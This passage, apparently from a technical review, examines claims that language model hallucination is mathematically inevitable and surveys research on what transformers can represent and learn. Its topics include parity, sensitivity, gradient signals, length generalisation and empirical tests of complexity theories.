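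Sikka and Sikka's first example is the task of listing every string of k symbols. With an alphabet of two symbols there are 2ᵏ strings, so no short answer can contain them all. This is a limit on the length of the output, and it applies equally to a person or any other program. They then extend the claim to counting the strings, which is much easier. For k = 30 the answer is 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824, which can be found by starting from 2 and doubling 29 times, without listing any strings. They mistake the number of steps in one slow method for the number the problem requires.

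### What the time hierarchy theorem shows

Sikka and Sikka support premise 2 with the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, discussed in the previous section. It states that if one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, some yes-or-no problem can be solved within the larger limit but not within the smaller one. The standard proof constructs such a problem by running each program on its own code for a limited time and defining the correct answer as the opposite of the program's output. This proves that hard problems exist, but it does not show that matrix multiplication, route planning or any other given task is one of them.

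According to Sikka and Sikka's theorem, a model will unavoidably hallucinate on any task in the prompt with a complexity of n³ or more, where n is smaller than the prompt length N. To apply the theorem to a given task, someone has to prove that every possible method is that slow, and nobody has done this for most practical tasks. One of their examples is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. But Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and nobody has proved that the task needs many more than n² operations.

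Even the schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices fits within the paper's own limit of N²d operations. A prompt that contains both matrices has a length N of at least 2n² tokens, so N²d is at least 4n⁴d, which is more than n³. For n = 100, the method takes a million multiplications, while N² alone is at least 400 million. Counting operations therefore does not establish whether a model can multiply the matrices correctly.

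Sikka and Sikka's example of checking is the travelling salesperson problem, where the task is to verify that a proposed route through n cities is the shortest. They assume that the checker has to compare every route, and for 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. But an exact method that Held and Karp published in 1962 takes on the order of n² × 2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities. Llama performs 260 times as many operations to read 17 tokens. The number of steps in Held and Karp's method still grows exponentially with the number of cities. Most theorists believe that no exact method avoids this, but nobody has proved it.

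They also argue that if a task takes n³ steps, checking the answer must take at least as many. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To check whether A × B = C, we can choose a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. An incorrect C passes this test with probability at most one half, so after 20 independent tests, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million. Freivalds published this method in the 1970s.

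Some natural problems are provably hard. Fischer and Rabin showed in 1974 that deciding whether statements about whole numbers are true takes doubly exponential time in the length of the statement, when the statements can use addition but not multiplication. Premise 2 easily holds for such a problem, even if a model writes a long answer. But it also holds for every other computer, so it does not show a weakness specific to language models.

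### Reasoning models and several models together

Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they do not believe reasoning models, which write many tokens before they answer, escape the argument, but they leave a full analysis for later. One of their reasons is that each token still comes from the same limited operation. But many limited steps together can do more than one step can, and transformers that write enough steps can solve every problem in P.

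The paper's other reason is that models can write far fewer tokens than many tasks would require, which is a real limit. It mentions work by Apple researchers on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs. With 20 discs, the solution has 1,048,575 moves, too many to write out in a window of 256,000 tokens. However, a model could write a short program that prints them. The running-time argument therefore works if the task needs more computation than the model's token budget allows and the model has to do all of it by writing tokens. This conclusion is much weaker than the paper's theorem.

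Sikka and Sikka also concede that several models working together can "obviously" do more than one model can. This is hard to reconcile with their answer on reasoning models. Suppose one copy of a model writes a partial solution and a second copy continues it. The computation is the same as if a single copy had written the first part, reread it and continued. If passing text between copies can overcome the limit, so can a chain of thought. The concession also weakens their claim that one agent cannot check another's work.

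The paper attracted little attention until Wired covered it in January 2026. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, wrote it with his son Varin, and it had not been peer reviewed. Vishal Sikka told Wired that there was no way language models could be reliable, but that people can build components around them that overcome the limitations. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* reported both remarks, but its headline reflects only the first.

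Futurism contrasts the argument with a paper by OpenAI researchers from a few months earlier. The researchers accepted that accuracy would never reach 100% but denied that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is a good reply to the claim that a model must give false answers, but it doesn't address the claim that some tasks are too hard for a model, since a model that abstains hasn't done the task.

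### A function that contradicts the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, give a more general argument that does not depend on speed or architecture:

1. At every stage of its training, a language model is a computable function, meaning that a program can work out its output for any input.
2. For every such model, there is a computable function f that the model fails to match at every stage of training.
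3. If f gives the correct answers, the model hallucinates.
4. Real language models are computable, so they will inevitably hallucinate.

The proof of premise 2 uses diagonalisation, a method that Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We put all possible questions in a list, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We train the model on the correct answers to the questions so far, see how it would answer the next one, and define the correct answer to be something else. For yes-or-no questions, the construction might begin like this:

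| Stage | Correct answers seen in training | Next question | Model's answer | Correct answer according to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | s₀ | Yes | No |
| 1 | s₀: no | s₁ | No | Yes |
| 2 | s₀: no; s₁: yes | s₂ | No | Yes |

Each stage gets at least one question wrong, so the model never matches f completely, however long it trains. A program can still compute f by running the model's training and changing each answer. To make every stage wrong about infinitely many questions, Xu and colleagues choose f so that its answer to each question differs from those of all stages so far, not just the current one. Such an answer always exists because there are infinitely many possible output strings and only finitely many to avoid. They also show that a single f can make every model on a list err, as long as a program can generate the list. Such a list can include all models that run in polynomial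 time.

The proof is correct, but the only property of language models it uses is that they are computable. It therefore applies equally to any other program that learns from examples, and to people if a program could in principle simulate them. Adding data, enlarging the network, changing the architecture or combining several models makes no difference, because the result is still a program. The limit that Sikka and Sikka describe differs on the last point, because they allow that several models together can do more than one.

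It is less clear whether the theorem applies to models that use tools. Xu and colleagues say it does not apply to a model with access to a database or a calculator, because the model then gets information about f from outside its training examples. They are right if somebody keeps the database up to date with the correct answers. But a model combined with a fixed calculator is still a single program, so the same construction gives a function that the combination gets wrong.

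Premise 4 also requires that the correct answers to real questions behave like f. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so hallucination must occur in the real one too. But f depends on the model's answers, not on facts about the world. If the model answers "Paris" when we ask for the capital of France, the construction can define "Paris" as incorrect. The theorem therefore proves that some answer key would make the model wrong, but not that the real answers form such a key.

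Another theorem by Xu and colleagues covers a more ordinary situation, in which a model learns an ordering, such as a ranking of films or the dates of events, from examples of which item comes first. For every model there is some computable ordering that it gets wrong for new pairs, because the examples do not determine the answer. If we know the order of ten films and hear the titles of two others, either of those two could rank higher, and any guess is wrong for some rankings. A model can avoid the mistake by declining to answer, and Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

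Xu and colleagues also conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids. There may be good reasons for this advice, but it does not follow from the theorem. The theorem applies equally to lift software, which would fail as a general problem solver but may make no errors in controlling a lift. The theorem also does not explain the errors that cause trouble in practice. Xu and colleagues mention an airline that was held liable after its chatbot gave a passenger incorrect advice, but an airline's rules are easy to compute. They acknowledge that their result does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities.

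### Infinitely many errors with a small probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They prove that a single assignment of acceptable answers exists for which every computable model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. No program can answer every input acceptably under this assignment, since that program would itself be a computable model without errors.

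They then show that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose we pick a positive whole number at random, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. There are infinitely many numbers above 20, but the probability of picking any of them is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. In the same way, a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error, if people almost never ask any of those questions.

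Their main theorem is that, for any assignment of acceptable answers and any fixed distribution of questions, a suitable training method can make the probability of an error as small as we like. The method needs enough training examples, drawn from the same distribution and all with acceptable answers. In the proof, the program simply stores the training answers in a table and returns an empty string for any question it has not seen. This works because very long questions are rare, so we can choose a length that few questions exceed. There are only finitely many questions up to that length, and with enough examples, almost every one that people actually ask will have appeared in training.

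This shows that infinitely many errors need not be frequent errors. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument does not explain them. They compare this to data compression, where engineers accept methods that fail on a large set of messages because those messages hardly ever occur. The comparison is less convincing when the rare questions are the important ones. A low average error rate does little to help a doctor who asks about a rare disease, or anyone whose opponent can choose the questions.

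The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors to disappear from real models. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the proof requires even more training examples than that for questions of that length. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the questions or their answers, no training method can do much better in the worst case. A model that answers new questions correctly after training on far less text must therefore be using regularities in language and in the world, and the theorem does not show which regularities a given training method will learn.

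## What training finds among the functions a model can represent

Many different functions fit any finite set of examples, so a learner that is right about new inputs must prefer some of these functions to others. This preference, called its inductive bias, comes in a transformer from the architecture, the initial weights and gradient descent. Gradient descent computes how quickly the loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds a function only if a series of such steps leads to it from the random initial weights.

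Transformers can represent parity but have trouble learning it. Chiang and Cholak could not find a solution like their hand-built parity network by training, and a small change to one of its weights raised the loss sharply. Recurrent networks learn parity easily, even for strings longer than those in training. Hahn and Rofin point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that the circuit classes do not predict this difference, because parity is in TC0. Hahn's earlier bound on the influence of a single symbol suggests that checking the first bit should also be hard, but transformers learn that well.

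### Average sensitivity

Hahn and Rofin's explanation uses average sensitivity. Take a random string, count the bits whose flip would change the answer, and average this count over all strings of the same length. For strings of three bits, the counts are:

| Number of 1s | Strings | Flips that change parity | Flips that change majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
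| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

For parity the average is 3. For majority it is (3·2 + 3·2)/8 = 1.5.

The gap in average sensitivity widens as the input gets longer. Parity's average sensitivity is always n, the number of bits, while majority's grows only in proportion to √n, because flipping one bit changes the majority only when the 1s and 0s are nearly balanced. At 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority. For checking the first bit, it is 1 at every length.

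### Sharp minima

We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each weight is a horizontal direction. Training ends at a low point, called a minimum. A minimum is sharp if a small step in a typical direction raises the loss a lot.

Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length must be in a very sharp minimum when inputs are long. They measure sharpness by adding a small random change to the weights and averaging the squared change in the output, with the two answers coded as +1 and −1. For a wide network that computes parity, this average is close to 1 or higher on long enough inputs, however small the change to the weights. Replacing every output with 0, halfway between the two answers, would give a value of 1.

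Attention dilutes each bit's influence as the string grows, so a network that is sensitive to every bit has to magnify tiny differences, either with large weights or with layer normalisation. If the standard deviation of a vector's entries is 0.001, layer normalisation magnifies differences 1,000 times. A random disturbance of size 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 0.01 and cuts the magnification to about 100, which is too little to keep the network sensitive to single bits.

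In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for three other functions (majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits) and hardly rose with length. When transformers learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell. These measurements exclude runs that failed to converge, so they don't show how often training found a solution.

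The same bias affects how a transformer fills in missing data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and then used them to label the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained to fit these functions on all 1,024 strings also ended in flatter minima than transformers trained on the originals.

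The theorem describes the shape of the loss landscape, not the path that training takes through it, and training did reach the sharp minimum at 25 bits. The theorem also doesn't specify the length at which the difficulty begins, and it covers only transformers without the mask that text generators use. Its clearest consequence is that a network with almost exactly the right weights for parity will still fail once the strings are long enough.

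### A gradient that hardly depends on the answer

Training faces a different obstacle when each example is a random string labelled with the parity of a hidden subset of its bits. Suppose the hidden subset is bits 1 and 3, and the learner's current guess is bits 1 and 2. The two parities agree only when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which happens half of the time. The guess includes one of the two correct bits but scores no better than chance, so the learner can't use the score to detect that it is close.

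*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that in such cases the gradient is nearly the same whatever the hidden subset is, for every architecture. With squared loss, the labels affect the gradient for a weight only through their correlation with a function determined by the network. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the squared correlations between a function of limited size and all the candidate parities add up to no more than a fixed limit. The function can therefore correlate strongly with only a few of them, and the average squared correlation is at most that limit divided by the number of candidates.

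With 32 hidden bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates. The part of the gradient that depends on which candidate is correct is typically about a billionth of the gradient's maximum size. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic causes relative errors of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which are large enough to obscure that part.

Other methods can still learn parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the 2017 result leaves open whether stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can do so, since a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the hidden subset from gradients on individual inputs. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) note that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, needs only as many examples as are proportional to the length of the string.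 It can combine individual examples freely, which training on the average gradient cannot do. They extend the negative result to finite training sets, but assume that the errors in the gradient may take the least helpful form.

The obstacle also depends on which strings the learner sees. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends it to other large classes of nearly unrelated functions, unless someone carefully tunes the distribution of inputs. Suppose the parity depends on two hidden bits, and each bit in the string is 1 with probability 0.1. The parity is then odd 18% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when the first hidden bit is 1. The value of a bit outside the subset makes no difference. Each hidden bit is therefore correlated with the parity on its own, which would not be true if 0 and 1 were equally likely.

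### The globality barrier

The gradient argument needs a large class of possible targets, but many tasks have only one target. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a measure for single tasks, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the counts of all tokens in the input, give non-negligible information about the answer.

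Their main example is a graph with 2n nodes, which form either one cycle of 2n nodes or two separate cycles of n nodes. The model receives a list of the edges and has to say whether two given nodes are connected. With n = 7, any six edges look the same in both cases, so a model has to combine at least seven edges to do better than guessing. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task at n = 7 and above within 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new graphs. Theorems about what transformers can represent don't explain the failure at n = 7, because the input has only 14 edges.

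Random graphs were much easier. With 24 nodes and 24 edges, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Nodes with many edges are more likely to be connected, and Abbe and colleagues found evidence that the transformer was using this statistical shortcut instead of following the paths.

"How Far Can Transformers Reason?" (Abbe et al., 2024) conjectures that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task exactly when the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. The paper proves only that a high degree prevents learning, and only for a variant of the cycle task with three cycles, under assumptions about the initial weights and noise in training.

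Globality cannot fully explain why parity is hard to learn. Its definition takes the token counts as given, and the number of 1s determines the parity of a whole string, so the conjecture predicts that this task is easy. Yet the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on it could not fit even their training data. Their transformers use a mask, which the conjecture doesn't cover, so this is not a strict counterexample, but sensitivity explains the failure better. Globality is the better explanation when the task is the parity of six hidden bits in a long string. Average sensitivity is then 6 at every length, so the theorem about sharp minima predicts no increase in difficulty as the string gets longer, but the number of candidate subsets keeps rising and the gradient carries less and less information about which one is correct.

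### Training on the intermediate steps

Both obstacles largely disappear if the training data include the intermediate steps. When a model writes the running parity after each bit, each step depends on only two earlier tokens. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness then stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

Kim and Suzuki arrange the parity computation for a hidden subset as a tree. With eight hidden bits, the model first computes the parity of four pairs, then combines these results in pairs, and then the last two. The training data include the correct value at every node. A 64-bit string has only 2,016 pairs of bits, and the right pair predicts its node perfectly while the others match it only by chance, so the gradient is noticeably larger at the two positions that matter. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole tree in a single update, provided it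 receives the correct earlier results at each step. Their transformer is very simple. Its attention depends only on position, and its feed-forward part is already built to compute the parity of two bits.

Kim and Suzuki also ran more ordinary training on 64-bit strings with up to 32 hidden bits. A model trained only on final answers did no better than chance, even with extra layers. It solved the task when it was given the correct earlier results at every step. A model trained on the same intermediate values, but made to continue from its own results, never got the final answer right with 32 hidden bits, because early errors spread to later steps. They fixed this with a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones produce useful values.

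In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer can represent the parity of any hidden subset of bits in their setting. Learning it without intermediate steps, however, takes a number of examples exponential in the number of hidden bits, if training has limited memory and passes over the data only a fixed number of times. They also prove that with steps that add one hidden bit at a time, the number of examples needed grows almost linearly with the length of the string. In their experiments on 100-bit strings, a small transformer with steps learned the parity even when it depended on all 100 bits. Without steps, ten million examples were not enough to learn the parity of four hidden bits.

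The limit on passes through the data matters. Wen and colleagues tested transformers on 20-bit strings with six hidden bits. Most learned the task without steps from 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible strings, when they could go through them up to 1,000 times. With steps, five passes were enough. More data could also hurt, as one transformer that succeeded with 50,000 examples failed with a million.

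Worked steps help by allowing extra computation and also by showing which bits to combine, information that the final answers give only when taken together. Abbe and colleagues prove that, for their three-cycle task, room to write intermediate tokens doesn't help if training doesn't supply the right ones. So what a model can learn about such a task from next-token training depends partly on whether the text shows the working or only the result.

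A transformer trained on correct worked examples can still learn too narrow a procedure. Abbe and colleagues trained one to trace six-step paths through a graph, and it failed on twelve-step paths. It succeeded when they restricted each new step to depend only on the question and the previous step, so that it had to learn one rule and repeat it. With the same restriction, transformers trained on parity with up to 30 bits handled 50 to 55 bits.

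### Growing weights and saturated attention

Training also affects which idealised transformer a real one resembles. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 saved stages in the training of a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model. The overall size of its weights, measured as the length of the vector containing them all, grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps.

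Larger weights concentrate attention on the highest-scoring positions. Suppose three positions have scores 2, 2 and 1, so softmax gives them 42%, 42% and 16% of the attention. If the query and key matrices both triple, the scores become 18, 18 and 9. The third position now gets about 0.006% and the other two share the rest equally, which is nearly saturated attention. Merrill and colleagues proved that if all weights keep growing at the same rate, the network approaches its saturated version. If training makes the weights grow this way, the theorems about saturated attention would describe the networks it produces as well as a simplified model.

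"Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training" tests how close trained models come to the saturated idealisation by multiplying all their weights by 1,000 and comparing the resulting vectors with the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In the final layer, T5 and XLNet scored at least 0.9 and RoBERTa scored 0.65. Four small models trained for the paper scored 1.00. The paper examines the heads of two of these, and most attended either to about one position or to nearly all of them, as the idealisation suggests.

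This link now looks weaker as a general claim. A score of 0.9 still leaves an angle of about 26 degrees between the vectors, and all these models are small by current standards. Growth is also slow, with nine times as many steps needed to triple the weights, and it depends on the training method. In Hahn and Rofin's parity experiments, weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling weights towards zero, made the weights shrink after the model had learned the task. But applying the TC0 limit to trained models no longer requires this link, because later proofs cover softmax attention at log precision without assuming saturation. Norm growth still helps to explain why some trained heads look almost discrete.

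### From short inputs to long ones

Training can also find a method that works on every training input but fails on longer ones. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows how transformers with few layers can simulate finite automata without going through the states one by one. For parity, one such shortcut is to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. This works at every length if the check works for every total. But a model trained on strings of up to 30 bits could instead memorise which totals from 0 to 30 are odd, and it would have no basis for answering when the total is 31. In practice, success on longer inputs varies widely between automata.

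Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, ask when a learner that prefers simple solutions will avoid this. For each length n, their idealised learner considers all transformers that give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one that is as simple as possible, or nearly so. A simple transformer has few layers and heads, low precision, small weights and little attention that depends only on the distance between far-apart positions. The last condition matters because short training inputs don't contain positions that far apart, so attention between them could otherwise be arbitrary.

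They prove that if one suitable algorithm handles the task at all lengths, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n tokens once n is large enough. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one fails at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure of every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain. Tasks with a program in a suitable version of C-RASP, the counting language introduced earlier, meet the condition. Majority has such a program, but parity does not.

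The idealised learner differs from real training in several ways. It must fit every short input, and even at 50 bits there are far too many strings to train on. It chooses a new transformer for each n, with no limit on width. Ordinary training does not minimise this measure of simplicity, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights favour low values of the term for distant positions. The theorem also gives no explicit bound on how large n has to be. Later work, such as *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), looks for one.

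The largest omission is gradient descent. The idealised learner is given a transformer that fits the data, however hard that transformer would be to find. If the data contained every 64-bit string, each labelled with the parity of the same 32 hidden positions, the idealised learner would identify those positions, because no other subset matches all the labels. A real transformer trained on the same data would have to find them by following a gradient that barely depends on which positions they are.

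## How well the proved limits predict trained models

A theorem about what transformers can represent predicts what a trained transformer will do only if we also assume that training finds a solution whenever one exists and that the idealised network in the theorem resembles the real one. Altabaa and colleagues tested such predictions by applying seven theories to the same tasks, then training models on those tasks and measuring how they performed.

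### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Earlier sections covered five of the theories: the star-free languages, AC0, TC0, C-RASP and average sensitivity. BAPO cuts a string in two and limits the information the later part can get about the earlier one. MPC treats the positions in a text as computers with little memory that exchange messages in rounds. For each theory, Altabaa and colleagues labelled a task "easy" if the theory's abstract model can solve it at every length and "hard" otherwise. Where no published result settled the label, they proved it themselves. For theories that give just an upper bound, such as TC0, "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task out.

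The 19 tasks range from checking whether all bits are 1 to deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. Each went through up to three tests:

- **Same length.** A four-layer transformer trained from scratch at one input size, from 8 to 256, and then faced new examples of that size. The training sets held 256 to 65,536 examples.
- **Longer inputs.** Transformers with two, four or eight layers trained on sizes 8 to 32 and then faced sizes up to 256. The team tried nine ways of encoding positions.
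- **Pretrained models.** Five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, received a description of the task and three solved examples, with reasoning disabled. Sizes went up to 128.

A task counted as easy in practice if the best run, or the best pretrained model, scored at least 90% at the largest size. For most tasks, a score of 0% means doing no better than the best constant answer. The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. For comparison, the last row shows how many predictions would be correct if every task were labeled hard.

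| Theory | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Hard" every time | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP is the most accurate of the theories that cover all the tasks. TC0, the class behind the best-known limits, is less accurate than simply predicting that every task is hard. On pretrained models, that simple rule is more accurate than every theory, because the models solved only two of the 17 tasks. C-RASP's 12 correct predictions there are therefore little evidence that it describes pretrained models.

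C-RASP's lead on longer inputs is more convincing, because other experiments agree. Huang and colleagues compared C-RASP with dot-depth, a standard measure of how complex a star-free language is. Transformers generalised to longer strings for a language of dot-depth 12 but not for one of dot-depth 2, and C-RASP accounted for the results much better than dot-depth did. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) similarly points out that length generalisation varies widely among tasks that are all in TC0. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes the framework based on C-RASP as the most predictive one its authors know. The seven-way comparison is also more credible because two of the three researchers behind it had helped to develop BAPO, which did not win.

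### Why "hard" is the safer prediction

Across all seven theories, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right in the same-length test, but only 47 of the 83 "easy" ones were. On pretrained models, 38 of 40 "hard" predictions and 11 of 69 "easy" ones were right.

Part of this gap exists because most of the tasks turned out to be hard. In the same-length test, a random "hard" label would be right 58% of the time and a random "easy" label 42%. The theories' labels were right 85% and 57% of the time, so both kinds of prediction were better than chance. On pretrained models, however, the theories' "easy" labels were right 16% of the time, compared with 12% for random ones.

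The rest of the gap arises because a "hard" prediction comes true if there is any one obstacle, while an "easy" prediction comes true only if suitable weights exist and training finds them with the data and time available. Binary addition is easy according to AC0, TC0 and MPC, yet the small transformers learned it only for short numbers. On longer numbers, their accuracy rose with more data and varied widely between runs, which suggests a difficulty in learning.

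In the same-length test, the six wrong predictions that a task would be hard involve only three tasks, and each reflects something the theory leaves out. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO don't allow averaging over the whole input, so they predict that majority is hard. Star-free and C-RASP predict that looking up the symbol at a given position is hard. C-RASP also predicts that the "one-hop" task is hard. In this task, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and reports the symbol after it. For example, in the string dbadca, the final a occurred earlier in third place, so the answer is d.

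Real attention heads can search by content in this way, and the transformers learned one hop. In 5 of the 27 combinations of network size and position encoding, they generalized from problems of size 32 to problems of size 256. But they learned two hops only on problems of size 8 and never learned three hops, although these tasks are easy according to every theory that covers them except C-RASP.

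### A correct prediction with the wrong reason

Star-free, AC0, C-RASP and sensitivity all correctly predicted that parity would be hard. This is very weak evidence for the first three, because the strings were only 8 bits long and accuracy on the 65,536 training examples still stayed between 49.7% and 59.1% in all five runs.

There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so the training set held about 256 copies of each. The network trained on each string about 2,048 times over its 2,048 updates. The test used the same strings, so it required no generalisation. A network of this size has about three million weights, more than enough to store 256 answers, so a limit on what transformers can represent at every length cannot explain this failure.

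Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real mechanism. That is plausible for long strings, but the theorem about sharp minima does not imply that 8 bits should already be a problem, and Hahn and Rofin trained transformers that learned parity on 25 bits. The training recipe probably matters too. It used a constant learning rate and a fixed number of updates, and a longer or differently tuned run might well have succeeded.

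Another example is checking whether a particular edge appears in a list of a graph's edges. This task is hard by the star-free and C-RASP criteria, and the small transformers failed at it when trained with only the final answers as labels. The team then placed the question before the list and labelled every edge according to whether it matched. The same kind of network then solved the task at every size except 128, where its best run reached 87%. The earlier failure came from the training signal or the order of the input, but the result doesn't show which because the team changed both at once.

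The choice of position encoding can also determine whether a transformer succeeds. In the same-length test, the transformers used rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and they handled Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting only up to size 64. In the test on longer inputs, one network with no position encoding except a start marker learned the task from sizes up to 32 and solved it up to 256. This fits C-RASP, whose program for Dyck-1 only counts brackets. However, only one of five runs succeeded, in only one of the 27 combinations.

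### Pretrained models with and without reasoning

With reasoning disabled, the pretrained models reliably solved only two tasks, checking whether all bits are 1 and finding an edge in a list. They failed on majority and on looking up a symbol by its position at size 128. The small transformers learned both, so the architecture alone cannot explain the failures. Altabaa and colleagues point to tokenization, training data and the effects of learning many tasks at once.

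Some of these tests were also unusually strict. The Dyck tasks required a model to list every token that could legally come next after each prefix of the string. At size 128, the model had to produce 257 lists, and a single mistake counted as failure. If its errors were independent, a model with 99.9% accuracy on each list would get all of them right only 77% of the time, below the 90% threshold.

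With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most of the task settings up to size 128. The exceptions were the Dyck tasks, binary addition and checking whether three bits at given positions are all 1. The format probably explains the failures on Dyck. In binary addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of the problems, depending on how the numbers were written, and these counted as wrong. Excluding them would raise accuracy at some intermediate sizes by up to 58 percentage points, but GPT-5 would still miss the threshold at the largest size. Checking three bits needs very little computation, so the limits on intermediate steps don't explain that failure.

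### The Chomsky hierarchy as an earlier predictor

Before these comparisons, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested whether that older hierarchy could predict which networks generalise to longer inputs. The hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they need. Regular tasks need only a finite automaton, context-free tasks also need a stack, and context-sensitive tasks need a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere.

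"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" reports results from 20,910 models trained on 15 tasks, with each architecture scored by its best run. Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise on tasks above the regular level. LSTMs solved regular tasks and tasks that need a counter, but only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Some networks fitted their training data perfectly but still failed on longer inputs, and more data did not help.

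The hierarchy describes recurrent networks fairly well, since they read a string in order as an automaton does, but it describes transformers poorly. The transformers in the newer comparison could not learn parity, which is at the lowest level. They did learn majority, which needs a counter, and generalized to inputs eight times as long. Delétang and colleagues had already noted that theoretical work placed transformers across the levels of the hierarchy rather than at a single level.

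### How trained models track state

Li and colleagues studied how small language models compose permutations. They trained the models, mainly one with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The model had to give the arrangement of the objects after every permutation. They then trained simple classifiers to read the arrangement from the vectors in each layer, and copied vectors from one run into another to see which ones changed the answer.

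The models consistently learned one of two methods. One combines blocks of permutations in pairs, so the block length doubles with each layer. The other first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the arrangements, then combines blocks to identify the correct one among those left. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model updated the arrangement one step at a time.

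Both methods worked almost perfectly up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly. The limit on fixed depth does not explain where they fail, because doubling covers 100 permutations in seven layers, and the main model's 12 layers would in principle be enough for 4,096. The trained weights evidently carry out the method only at lengths that appeared in training.

The method that starts with odd and even is also surprising, because it requires a kind of parity over 100 tokens, while the networks in the other study failed on 8 bits. The most likely reason is that these models received the correct answer after every step, which makes parity much easier to learn. Pretraining also affected which method the models learned. In one family, pretrained models usually learned to combine blocks directly, while those without pretraining usually started with odd and even.

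These models trained specifically on permutations. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) also tests models without such training. Its benchmark, StateBench, has four levels, which correspond to ways of changing variables in a program:

| Level | Example | Typical share of steps where a change could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4, never changed | 0.08 |
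| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | 0.08 |
| Self-reference | x = x + 5 | 0.76 |
| Swap | x and y exchange values | 0.75 |

The paper proves that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, transformers with saturated attention and log precision can solve the first three levels and no others at every length. Trained transformers with 275 million parameters learned the write-once and overwriting levels on sequences of up to 256 assignments, but made errors on longer ones. They did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Models built from Gated DeltaNet layers generalised perfectly up to 64,000 assignments on every level except swaps. Versions with negative eigenvalues handled swaps up to about ten times the training length.

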